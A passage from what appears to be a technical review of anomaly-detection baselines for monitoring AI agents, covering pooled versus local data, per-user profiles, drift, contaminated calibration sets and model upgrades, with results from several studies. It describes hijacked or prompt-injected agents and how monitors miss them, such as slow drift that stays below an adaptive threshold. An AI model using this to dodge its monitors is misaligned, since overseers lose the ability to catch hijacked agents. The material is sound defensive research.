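The full room-booking run is "read", "book", "read", so it also contains the step from "book" back to "read". Suppose half of the pooled steps after "book" are "read", as are all 8 local ones. With pooled data alone, the run's mean surprisal is 2.65 nats, above the earlier threshold of 2. With the blend it is 1.01, so this person's room booking no longer raises an alert.

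Local data can also make a step more suspicious. Suppose 20% of the pool's steps after "read" export a customer list, because the pool includes many marketing teams. A billing office then joins and never exports one. An export at that office would have a surprisal of 1.6 nats on the first day, 2.3 after 20 local steps and 5.5 after 1,000. The blend can therefore catch a hijacked billing assistant that a shared baseline would miss, but not in the office's first days.

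Using m is like adding m imaginary steps to the local data, with the same frequencies as the pool. The table gives the surprisal of a booking for different values of m.

| m | After 2 local steps, 1 a booking | After 20 local steps, 8 of them bookings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

A small m lets the baseline adapt quickly, but then a single booking, which could have been an attack, is enough to make the next one look ordinary. Raising m reduces the effect of a few odd runs, but people who book rooms get false alarms for longer.

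The right value depends on how much deployments differ. If the true probability of a step varies between deployments according to a beta distribution with mean p and variance v, the matching value is

m = p(1 − p)/v − 1

For a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, m is about 24. If the standard deviation is 0.005, m is about 395, because the pool is then a much better guide to any one deployment. An operator needs data from several deployments to estimate v. The value of m can also differ between steps, since deployments may be very similar in what follows a search but differ widely in what follows a booking.

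Intrusion-detection researchers have used the same formula, under the name Dirichlet process. Perusquía and colleagues report its results on 58 days of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a simulated attack compromised four computers. The method scored how surprising each connection was and ranked the computers by their combined scores. The compromised computers ranked 5th, 94th, 5,347th and 7,172nd, so an analyst working down the list would have found two at most.

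A refinement called the Pitman–Yor process did somewhat better, ranking them 1st, 74th, 2,754th and 6,984th, although that version also combined the scores differently. It relies more on the starting probabilities when a computer keeps doing new things. Applied to agents, the pool's share of the blend would be

(m + kσ) / (local total + m)

where k is the number of different next steps seen so far and σ is between 0 and 1. With m = 20, σ = 0.5 and 20 local steps, the pool's share is 53% for a user who has taken only 2 kinds of step and 70% for one who has taken 16. This seems sensible for agents, because a user who is still trying out tools will probably try more of them.

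### An agent with no history

*agentnorm*, an open-source Python package, applies five separate checks to each agent run. Its developer fitted the checks to one population of runs, then used them to score harmless runs by a real agent that was not part of that population. The results are in the package's documentation, and nobody appears to have reviewed them.

| Check | What it looks for | Harmless runs flagged | After the fix |
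|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Unusually large amounts of returned data | 0% | 0% |
| Sequence | An unusual order of calls | 0% | 0% |
| Scope | Access to another principal's data | 0% | 0% |
| New tool | A tool this agent has never used | 100% | 0% |
| Rate | An unusual number of calls | 53.6% | Switched off |

The new-tool check flagged every run because every tool was new for this agent. The volume check flagged no runs. It is a hierarchical model, which pulls its estimate for a new agent towards the average for other agents, much as the blending formula does.

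The developer's fix was to decide separately what each check should do without history. The volume, sequence and new-tool checks use pooled data. The scope check needs no history because it tests what the principal is entitled to see. The rate check switches off, because a triage agent that makes three calls is no guide to a reporting agent that makes forty. (The documentation is inconsistent about the sequence check, which it describes as pooled in one place and switched off for new agents in another.)

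The fix removed all the false alarms, and the checks still caught every attack in the developer's five simulated families. In a separate test on synthetic runs, the checks caught nearly every case of an agent repeating one call ten times, and 98.7% of runs with three extra copies of normal calls. But for a new agent version with no history, they caught neither kind of anomaly in any of 1,000 runs, because they were switched off.

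The volume check's perfect score on harmless runs is also weak evidence that it works well, because it seldom flags anything. In the synthetic test, its threshold was 4.5 standard deviations above normal. With false positives limited to 1%, the checks caught 69% of cases where one result was 100 times its usual size and under 5% where it was 10 times its usual size. The test on real traffic was small too, with one deployment and tens of runs. If there were 30 harmless runs, a true false-positive rate of 9% could still have produced no flags.

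Running several checks also requires more local data. To keep the combined false-positive rate near 1%, *agentnorm* gives each of its five checks a budget of 0.2%, which takes about 500 calibration runs instead of 99. With fewer runs, the software uses the highest score so far as the threshold and warns that false alarms will exceed the budget.

### Starting from the wrong kind of work

Pooled data can be worse than none if they come from very different work. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, tested this with AcMAS, a detector for groups of agents that work together. AcMAS takes the last hidden state h from each response an agent writes, scales it to length 1, and averages these vectors over normal runs to get a centre μ. The anomaly score of a new response is

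δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

The centre comes from normal runs only, but the researchers used labelled attacks to choose the threshold, so AcMAS isn't strictly a one-class detector.

The researchers built a centre by averaging 100 runs in which agents answered common-sense questions. They then moved the detector to the two collections whose normal runs were furthest from that centre, InjecAgent and PoisonRAG. In InjecAgent, attackers tamper with what the agents' tools return, and in PoisonRAG, they plant false information in the agents' memories. The researchers gradually added normal runs from each new collection to the average.

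| Local normal runs added | InjecAgent: F1 | InjecAgent: false-positive rate | PoisonRAG: F1 | PoisonRAG: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.49 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.56 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.83 | 19% |
| 150 | 0.58 | 70% | 0.90 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.86 | 16% | 0.92 | 7% |
| 250 | 0.89 | 10% | 0.93 | 6% |
| 300 | 0.92 | 7% | 0.93 | 6% |

AcMAS scored an F1 of 0.49 by flagging every run, including all the normal ones. Any detector that flags everything gets this score when about a third of the test cases are attacks. On InjecAgent, AcMAS was still flagging every run after 100 local runs.

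Adding local runs to the average with equal weight is the same as using the blending formula with m = 100, which was far too large for such different work. When Xu and colleagues computed the centre from only one collection's runs, F1 rose steeply between 5 and 20 runs and levelled off at around 50. On all five collections, F1 with 50 runs was less than 0.03 below F1 with 100. They therefore suggest that an operator who knows the work has changed should discard the old centre and compute a new one from 50 to 100 local runs. On InjecAgent, 50 local runs were useless when mixed with 100 unrelated ones, but would probably have worked well alone.

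This is a harsh test of pooling because the starting data came from a single kind of task. A pool drawn from many deployments would probably include some tool use and resemble InjecAgent more closely. The threshold may also explain part of the failure. The researchers give no AUROC for this test, so AcMAS might have ranked attacks above normal runs from the start. If so, resetting the threshold on local runs would have helped much sooner.

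An operator can check for such a mismatch with little effort. If a pooled baseline flags most of the first 20 local runs and a reviewer finds nothing wrong with them, the operator should reduce m or drop the pool.

### Baselines for individual principals

A baseline for each principal might show when somebody else has taken over their agent. Shavit tested this with 12 synthetic principals. He sorted AgentDojo's 40 office tasks into four families by main tool (email, calendar, drive or other) and gave each principal a random mix of the families and a typical speed. Each session was a sequence of 20 to 30 tasks, with about 51 calls in total.

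Every principal had 24 normal sessions for training, 8 for validation and 20 for testing, plus 20 test sessions for each of three attacks. In a takeover, the session switches partway through to tasks from the principal whose task mix differs most. In gradual drift, tasks from that other mix become steadily more common after 40% of the session. In a hijack, a planted instruction causes some of the calls in one or two tasks.

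He compared two baselines, both using the Mahalanobis distance over windows of 20 calls. The per-principal baseline learns from the principal's earlier normal sessions. The per-session baseline learns only from the current session and starts scoring at the 20th call. The table gives the share of the attacker's calls that each detector caught at a 5% false-positive rate, where guessing would catch 5%.

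| Detector | Takeover | Gradual drift | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session baseline | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Per-principal baseline | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Per-principal baseline with audit scores | 19.5% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Intent audit alone | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |

The principal's history helped most against takeovers, doubling the share of calls caught. For gradual drift, the per-session baseline did about as well without any history (AUROC 0.765, compared with 0.697 for the per-principal baseline). Neither baseline is good enough to use as an alarm by itself. A 5% false-positive rate per call means two or three false flags in an average normal session, and even the best detector missed three quarters of an intruder's calls.

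The learned baselines were barely better than guessing at detecting hijacks, probably because one or two hijacked tasks hardly change a window of 20 calls. The intent audit did far better on hijacks but no better than guessing on takeover and drift, where its plan comes from the intruder's requests.

Shavit hoped that combining the two methods would help, so he added the average, trend and variance of recent audit scores to the baselines' features. The per-session results hardly changed. The per-principal baseline got worse at detecting takeover and drift, and better at detecting hijacks only because it repeated some of what the audit had already found. The added scores made no difference on calls the audit had allowed, although only 59 of those calls were malicious. He suggests checking calls against a principal's standing role instead of the current request, so that an intruder's requests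 would themselves look out of place, but he didn't test this.

Training on 24 sessions takes around 600 tasks per principal, or more than two years of work for someone who gives the agent one task every working day. Those sessions contain about 1,200 calls, while the covariance matrix of the 47 features for an agent with 20 tools has 1,128 distinct entries to estimate. A simpler profile might therefore work as well or better with the same history.

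Short sessions are also a problem. When Shavit cut them to about 20 calls, the per-session baseline could score only a tenth of the calls, and its AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. Results for browser agents also suggest that distinctive behaviour takes a while to emerge. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes a supervised classifier that identifies which agent produced a run. Its mean F1 across agents was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

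These principals are probably harder to tell apart than real people, since they all draw on the same 40 tasks and differ only in their mix of tasks and how fast they work. Real users also have their own contacts, files and habits. But real users change jobs and take on new projects, whereas these principals keep the same mix of tasks throughout.

### Pooling across organisations

A broad pool needs runs from many organisations, and few of them will want to hand over logs full of customer data. Federated learning lets them train a shared model without doing so. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own logs and sends only the parameter changes to a coordinator, which combines them and returns an updated model for the next round. *FedLAD* (2025) presents a testbed for training anomaly detectors this way, but it uses logs from computer systems, not AI agents.

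A bigram model would need only one round, in which each organisation could send its table of counts for the coordinator to add up. But if one organisation had a million steps and 50 others had a thousand each, the largest would supply 95% of the total. Averaging the organisations' probabilities instead would give each organisation equal weight. Comparing those probabilities would also help the coordinator choose m, once it had allowed for random variation in small tables.

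*DP-FlogTinyLLM* (2026) points out that shared model updates can reveal private information even when the logs stay local. It combines federated learning with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. This noise could harm anomaly detection, which depends on rare events. Adding or subtracting about 5 barely changes a count of 600, but it can hide a tool that an organisation used three times, or make it look as if the organisation used a tool that it never did. The paper also mentions that logs differ between sites, the same difficulty that AcMAS had. Like *FedLAD*, it deals with system logs, so it is still unclear how much pooling across organisations would shorten the cold start for agents.

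A simpler option is to share summaries. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposes a format for exchanging signed baselines between organisations, so that an agent can keep its history when it moves. A baseline would record, for example, how often the agent acts, how many different tools it uses, what a task costs and how concentrated its payments are among recipients. These fields could support a check on volume or rate, but they omit the order of calls, so the format would have to be extended to support a bigram model.

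The proposal also includes peer groups of agents that share a purpose, deployment, framework or role. A recognised authority would have to vouch for each member, because an attacker could otherwise place an agent in a group with looser norms. Sharif recommends treating even these summaries as confidential, since they may reveal how an organisation's users behave. The document is an individual's draft, not an adopted internet standard, and it contains no measurements.

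## Keeping a baseline current and free of bad data

A baseline describes past runs, so it goes out of date when the agent or its work changes. A company might rewrite the agent's instructions, add a tool or switch to a new language model. Users who began by asking for meeting summaries may start asking for whole reports. Refitting the baseline on recent runs keeps it current, but any attacks among those runs then count as normal behaviour.

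Some changes happen without the operator doing anything. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a new model version or an updated document collection can change a product's behaviour while its code stays the same. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that in March 2023 GPT-4 began to follow instructions differently and write code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. No monitoring system raised an alert, and developers worked out what had happened from forum posts about a week later.

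A baseline of tool calls can also miss a change. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a legal agent whose search index fills with outdated case law because of a faulty data pipeline. The agent would probably make the same calls in the same order as before, but cite invalid precedents.

### A new tool in a trip planner

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LumiMAS*, tested what happens to a detector when developers change the application after training. LumiMAS monitors groups of cooperating agents and scores their runs by reconstruction error, using the agents' text and measurements such as running time and token counts. The researchers simulated over 2,000 normal runs of each application and trained the detector only on normal runs. But they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on 200 further runs, half of them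 anomalous, so LumiMAS isn't strictly a one-class detector.

Two changes were made to a trip planner with three agents. One reworded an agent's description without changing its meaning, and the other gave the agents a weather tool.

| Application | Anomalous runs caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% | 25% |
| Agent description reworded | 90% | 27% |
| Weather tool added | 100% | 89% |

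Rewording made little difference. If this test used 100 normal runs, like the paper's other test sets, rewording added only two false positives. Adding the tool made the detector hardly better than picking runs at random. If 2% of runs were anomalous, its precision would fall from about 7% to 2.2%. A new tool may change runs even when no agent calls it, because its description usually goes into the prompt and LumiMAS counts prompt tokens.

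Solomon and colleagues conclude that a tool change requires retraining, but they give no results for a retrained detector. Training takes about five minutes on a graphics processor or 68 minutes without one, but a deployment with 100 runs a day would need 20 days to collect enough new normal runs to replace the original 2,000. Dang did measure recovery after a tool change when he tested Praetor, and most of the failures disappeared once he updated the profile.

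LumiMAS also has a language model that reviews alerts, which might help during the wait. In a test with planted misinformation on the unchanged trip planner, this review cut the false-positive rate from 27% to 7%, but it also cut the share of attacks caught from 90% to 75%. The researchers didn't test the review after the tool change.

### Baselines that update after every run

An operator can avoid sudden retraining by letting the baseline move a little after each run. The usual method is the exponentially weighted average:

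new baseline = (1 − w) × old baseline + w × latest run

The update weight w is between 0 and 1. With w = 0.1, the latest run supplies 10% of the baseline, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. With a larger w, each run's share shrinks faster as new runs are added.

Suppose an assistant makes 10 calls in a typical run, and users' requests slowly grow so that each run is longer than the last by d = 0.05 calls. Each update closes a share w of the gap between the run and the baseline, and the next run widens it again by d:

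next gap = (1 − w) × gap + d

The gap stops changing when w × gap equals d, so it settles at d/w. The table ignores random variation and compares two update weights for a detector that flags any run more than 2 calls above the baseline.

| | w = 0.01 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after long, steady growth of 0.05 calls a run | 5 calls | 0.5 calls |
| Runs flagged after a sudden, lasting rise of 5 calls | 92 | 9 |
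| Fastest steady growth that never raises an alert | 0.02 calls a run | 0.2 calls a run |

With the slow baseline, the detector flags every run from the 51st onwards, although users are only asking for slightly more work each time. The fast baseline avoids these false alarms, but an attacker who raises the number of calls by just under 0.2 each run could have the agent making nearly 200 extra calls a run after 1,000 runs, without an alert. Shavit's drift test showed that gradual change is hard to detect even with a baseline that doesn't update.

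Leaving flagged runs out of the update keeps sudden attacks out of the baseline. But a harmless jump of 5 calls then raises alerts indefinitely, because the detector flags every new run and the baseline never moves. Somebody has to review the first few alerts and decide whether the change is legitimate.

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) presents a monitor called AMDM. It needs no labelled attacks, although the operator tunes it on a quiet period of normal work. AMDM converts each measurement, such as cost or response time, into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is from its recent average. It combines the z-scores into five scores for areas such as efficiency and safety, and compares each with its own exponentially weighted average. It then uses the Mahalanobis distance to detect unusual combinations of the five scores.

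Shukla simulated agents working on software modernisation, data quality and credit-risk memos, and made some drift from their goals. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| Method | Delay before detection | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| Weighted averages only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| AMDM | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

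The 0.9% probably comes from a fairly strict threshold. When Shukla set thresholds to catch 95% of all the simulated anomalies, AMDM's false-positive rate was 7.5%, compared with 18.6% for fixed thresholds. At 2% prevalence, about 21% of AMDM's alerts would be correct. He also collected 8,400 events from two weeks of a real office assistant, and two people independently labelled the anomalies. The paper gives no separate results for these events, so its figures are evidence about simulated agents.

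AMDM's design suggests that it detects the start of a drift better than its continuation. By default, it calculates each z-score from the last 80 values and keeps a weighted average of the z-scores in which each new one has a weight of 0.25, so an old score's weight halves in under three updates. If a measurement rises steadily across the whole window with little random variation, its z-score stays at about 1.7. The weighted average soon reaches the same value, so the gap between the two disappears while the measurement is still rising.

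### When "normal" runs include attacks

Suppose an operator calibrates a detector on 1,000 supposedly normal runs, but 20 of them are bad and have the 20 highest scores. For a 1% false-positive rate, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the 991st-lowest score. The bad runs fill places 981 to 1,000, so the threshold is the 11th-lowest score among them. If future attacks score like these 20, the detector will miss about half of them, whereas with a clean calibration set it would catch nearly all.

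The operator is unlikely to notice, because the false-positive rate falls too. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, derive a limit on it:

false-positive rate ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

Here α is the target rate, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of normal and bad calibration runs, and F is the average share of the bad runs that score at or below the threshold. In the example, F is 11/20 and the limit is about 0.1%, a tenth of the target. If all the bad runs had low scores, F would be 1 and the limit would be 1.02%, so they would hardly affect the threshold. In experiments on nine datasets, none of them of agent runs, bad calibration data also usually reduced both false alarms and detection.

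Bad runs in the training data are a separate problem, because the model learns to treat them as normal. In the bigram example, none of the 100 steps after "read" was "send", so the surprisal of "send" was 4.66 nats. If two of those steps had been hijacked "send" steps, the surprisal would have been 3.56 nats. Bühler and colleagues' results showed that training only on successful runs doesn't prevent this.

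Anomalies in the training data harm some detectors more than others. *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2023) reports that they worsen detectors based on reconstruction-type errors. In *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023), a detector of faults in images performed about equally well when up to 2% of its training data was anomalous. Detectors for agents may be more vulnerable than this image detector if an attacker repeats one kind of attack until it becomes a familiar pattern.

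### Trimming, reviewing and keeping a reference set

The simplest remedy is to delete the runs with the highest scores. This works perfectly in the example only because the operator deletes exactly the 20 bad runs. If all 1,000 runs had been normal, deleting the top 20 would have raised the false-positive rate from 1% to about 2.9%, because the threshold would have dropped to the 972nd-lowest original score. Bashari and colleagues found the same kind of error in their experiments.

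Other methods try to clean the training data automatically. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) train a network to rebuild the examples and track how closely it reproduces each one early in training. This accuracy tends to change in unusual ways for bad examples, so the method removes examples whose accuracy curves have few close neighbours. Across eight detectors and ten datasets, it improved F1 by 11.2% on average. The method doesn't require an estimate of how many examples are bad. The accuracy of such an estimate may matter less than it seems, since *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues, 2024) found that a wrong guess about the share of bad data did not harm the performance of robust detectors on six benchmarks.

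The 2026 method treats every anomaly in the training data as harmful noise, although its designers acknowledge that some rare examples may be useful. For an agent, it could remove the accountant's yearly tax export and the first room bookings, so the detector would keep flagging both. *RoCA* (2025), a paper on time series, makes the related criticism that methods that give suspicious examples no weight in retraining waste what those examples could teach the model about anomalies.

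Reviewing suspicious runs before removing them avoids most of these mistakes. Bashari and colleagues have a person label the highest-scoring calibration examples, for instance the top 50, and remove only the confirmed bad ones. In the example, this would find all 20 bad runs and keep the 30 unusual but normal ones. In their experiments, this caught more anomalies while keeping the false alarm rate within its target, and it helped most when the target was low and there were few bad examples. The review can't find bad runs with low scores, such as the theft whose steps were read, draft and send, which averaged only 0.35 nats.

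A fixed reference set helps catch slower changes. The operator keeps some reviewed runs out of the baseline updates and regularly compares the current baseline with them. In the earlier example, this would reveal that a typical run had grown from 10 calls to over 200, even if no single run had raised an alert.

Scoring the saved runs again also shows whether the monitor itself has changed, for instance because the provider has updated the language model it relies on. *Who Drifted* (2026) applies this idea to language models that grade other systems. A change in the graded system affects only new cases, but a change in the grader also affects its scores on a fixed set of cases that people have labelled.

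A reference set also goes out of date. In *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a system that compares users' prompts with a fixed set of examples, users mark alerts as right or wrong, and the developers use these labels to propose new examples. The system then evaluates the old and proposed sets, which should catch updates that make detection worse. Users label borderline cases first, which the developers estimate cuts labelling work by a factor of ten, but they haven't tested this with users. No one appears to have published a test of any of these remedies on the training runs of an agent detector.

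### After an upgrade

An operator first has to know that the agent has changed. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends pinning the model version, logging it with every decision and replaying recorded scenarios at each update. Replaying the same scenarios keeps the tasks constant, so any difference in behaviour comes from the agent.

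*RADE* (2026) measures the difference between an agent's old and new versions as the share of requests for which they choose different outcomes, such as answering or passing the request to a person. If they differ on 30 of 200 saved requests, the share is 15%. An agent can also choose differently when nothing has changed, so the operator should run the old version twice to see how often its own choices differ. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends running every test item several times. The *RADE* measure doesn't detect changes within an outcome, such as when an agent still answers but now emails the answer to someone.

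The operator then has three main choices.

| Choice | What it needs | Published evidence on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the baseline | New normal runs for training, and more for the threshold | Praetor recovered after a tool change; no test found after a model upgrade |
| Reset only the threshold | At least 99 new normal runs for a 1% false-positive rate | Tests in new domains; no test found after an upgrade |
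| Use old and new baselines together | Both baselines, and two scores for every run | No test found |

Resetting the threshold is enough if the upgrade raises all scores by about the same amount. In *OpenClawBench*, performance fell only slightly when one language model was held out, which suggests this may be so, but that detector was supervised. A new threshold also can't fix a bad ranking, as the tests in new domains showed. Suppose the upgraded agent reads every document twice. In the bigram model, "read" after "read" has a surprisal of 4.66 nats, the same as the suspicious email ("send" after "read"). If the detector uses the highest surprisal in a run, any threshold that accepts the second reading also accepts the email. After retraining on 100 new steps, 50 of them second readings, the surprisal of a second reading falls to 0.73 while that of the email stays at 4.66.

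An operator can switch gradually by using both baselines, but has to decide how to combine them. Raising an alert when either baseline flags a run would cause too many false alarms if the old one flags most normal runs, as LumiMAS did after the tool change. Requiring both to flag a run would miss any attack that resembles the old behaviour or the new. It is safer to leave most users on the old version of the agent while a few try the new one and supply runs for its baseline, but this is possible only if the provider still offers the old model.

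*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a much stricter rule for new model versions. The operator suspends the agent, discards its baseline and restarts the agent only after building and validating a new baseline. The agent never runs unmonitored, but it does no ordinary work while suspended, so the new baseline has to come from test tasks. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026) describes a more gradual response for agents that manage mobile networks. The system first recalibrates, then retrains the agent on recent data, then replaces it with another agent, and finally falls back on fixed rules. An operator could update a monitor in the same order, from least to most disruptive. The paper leaves the choice of drift test and threshold to a later deployment study.

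If the agent keeps working while the operator collects runs for a new baseline, an attack in that period can go unnoticed and end up in the training data. In the meantime, the operator can check the agent's actions against users' requests, which requires no history, and have someone review the highest-scoring runs before training on them.
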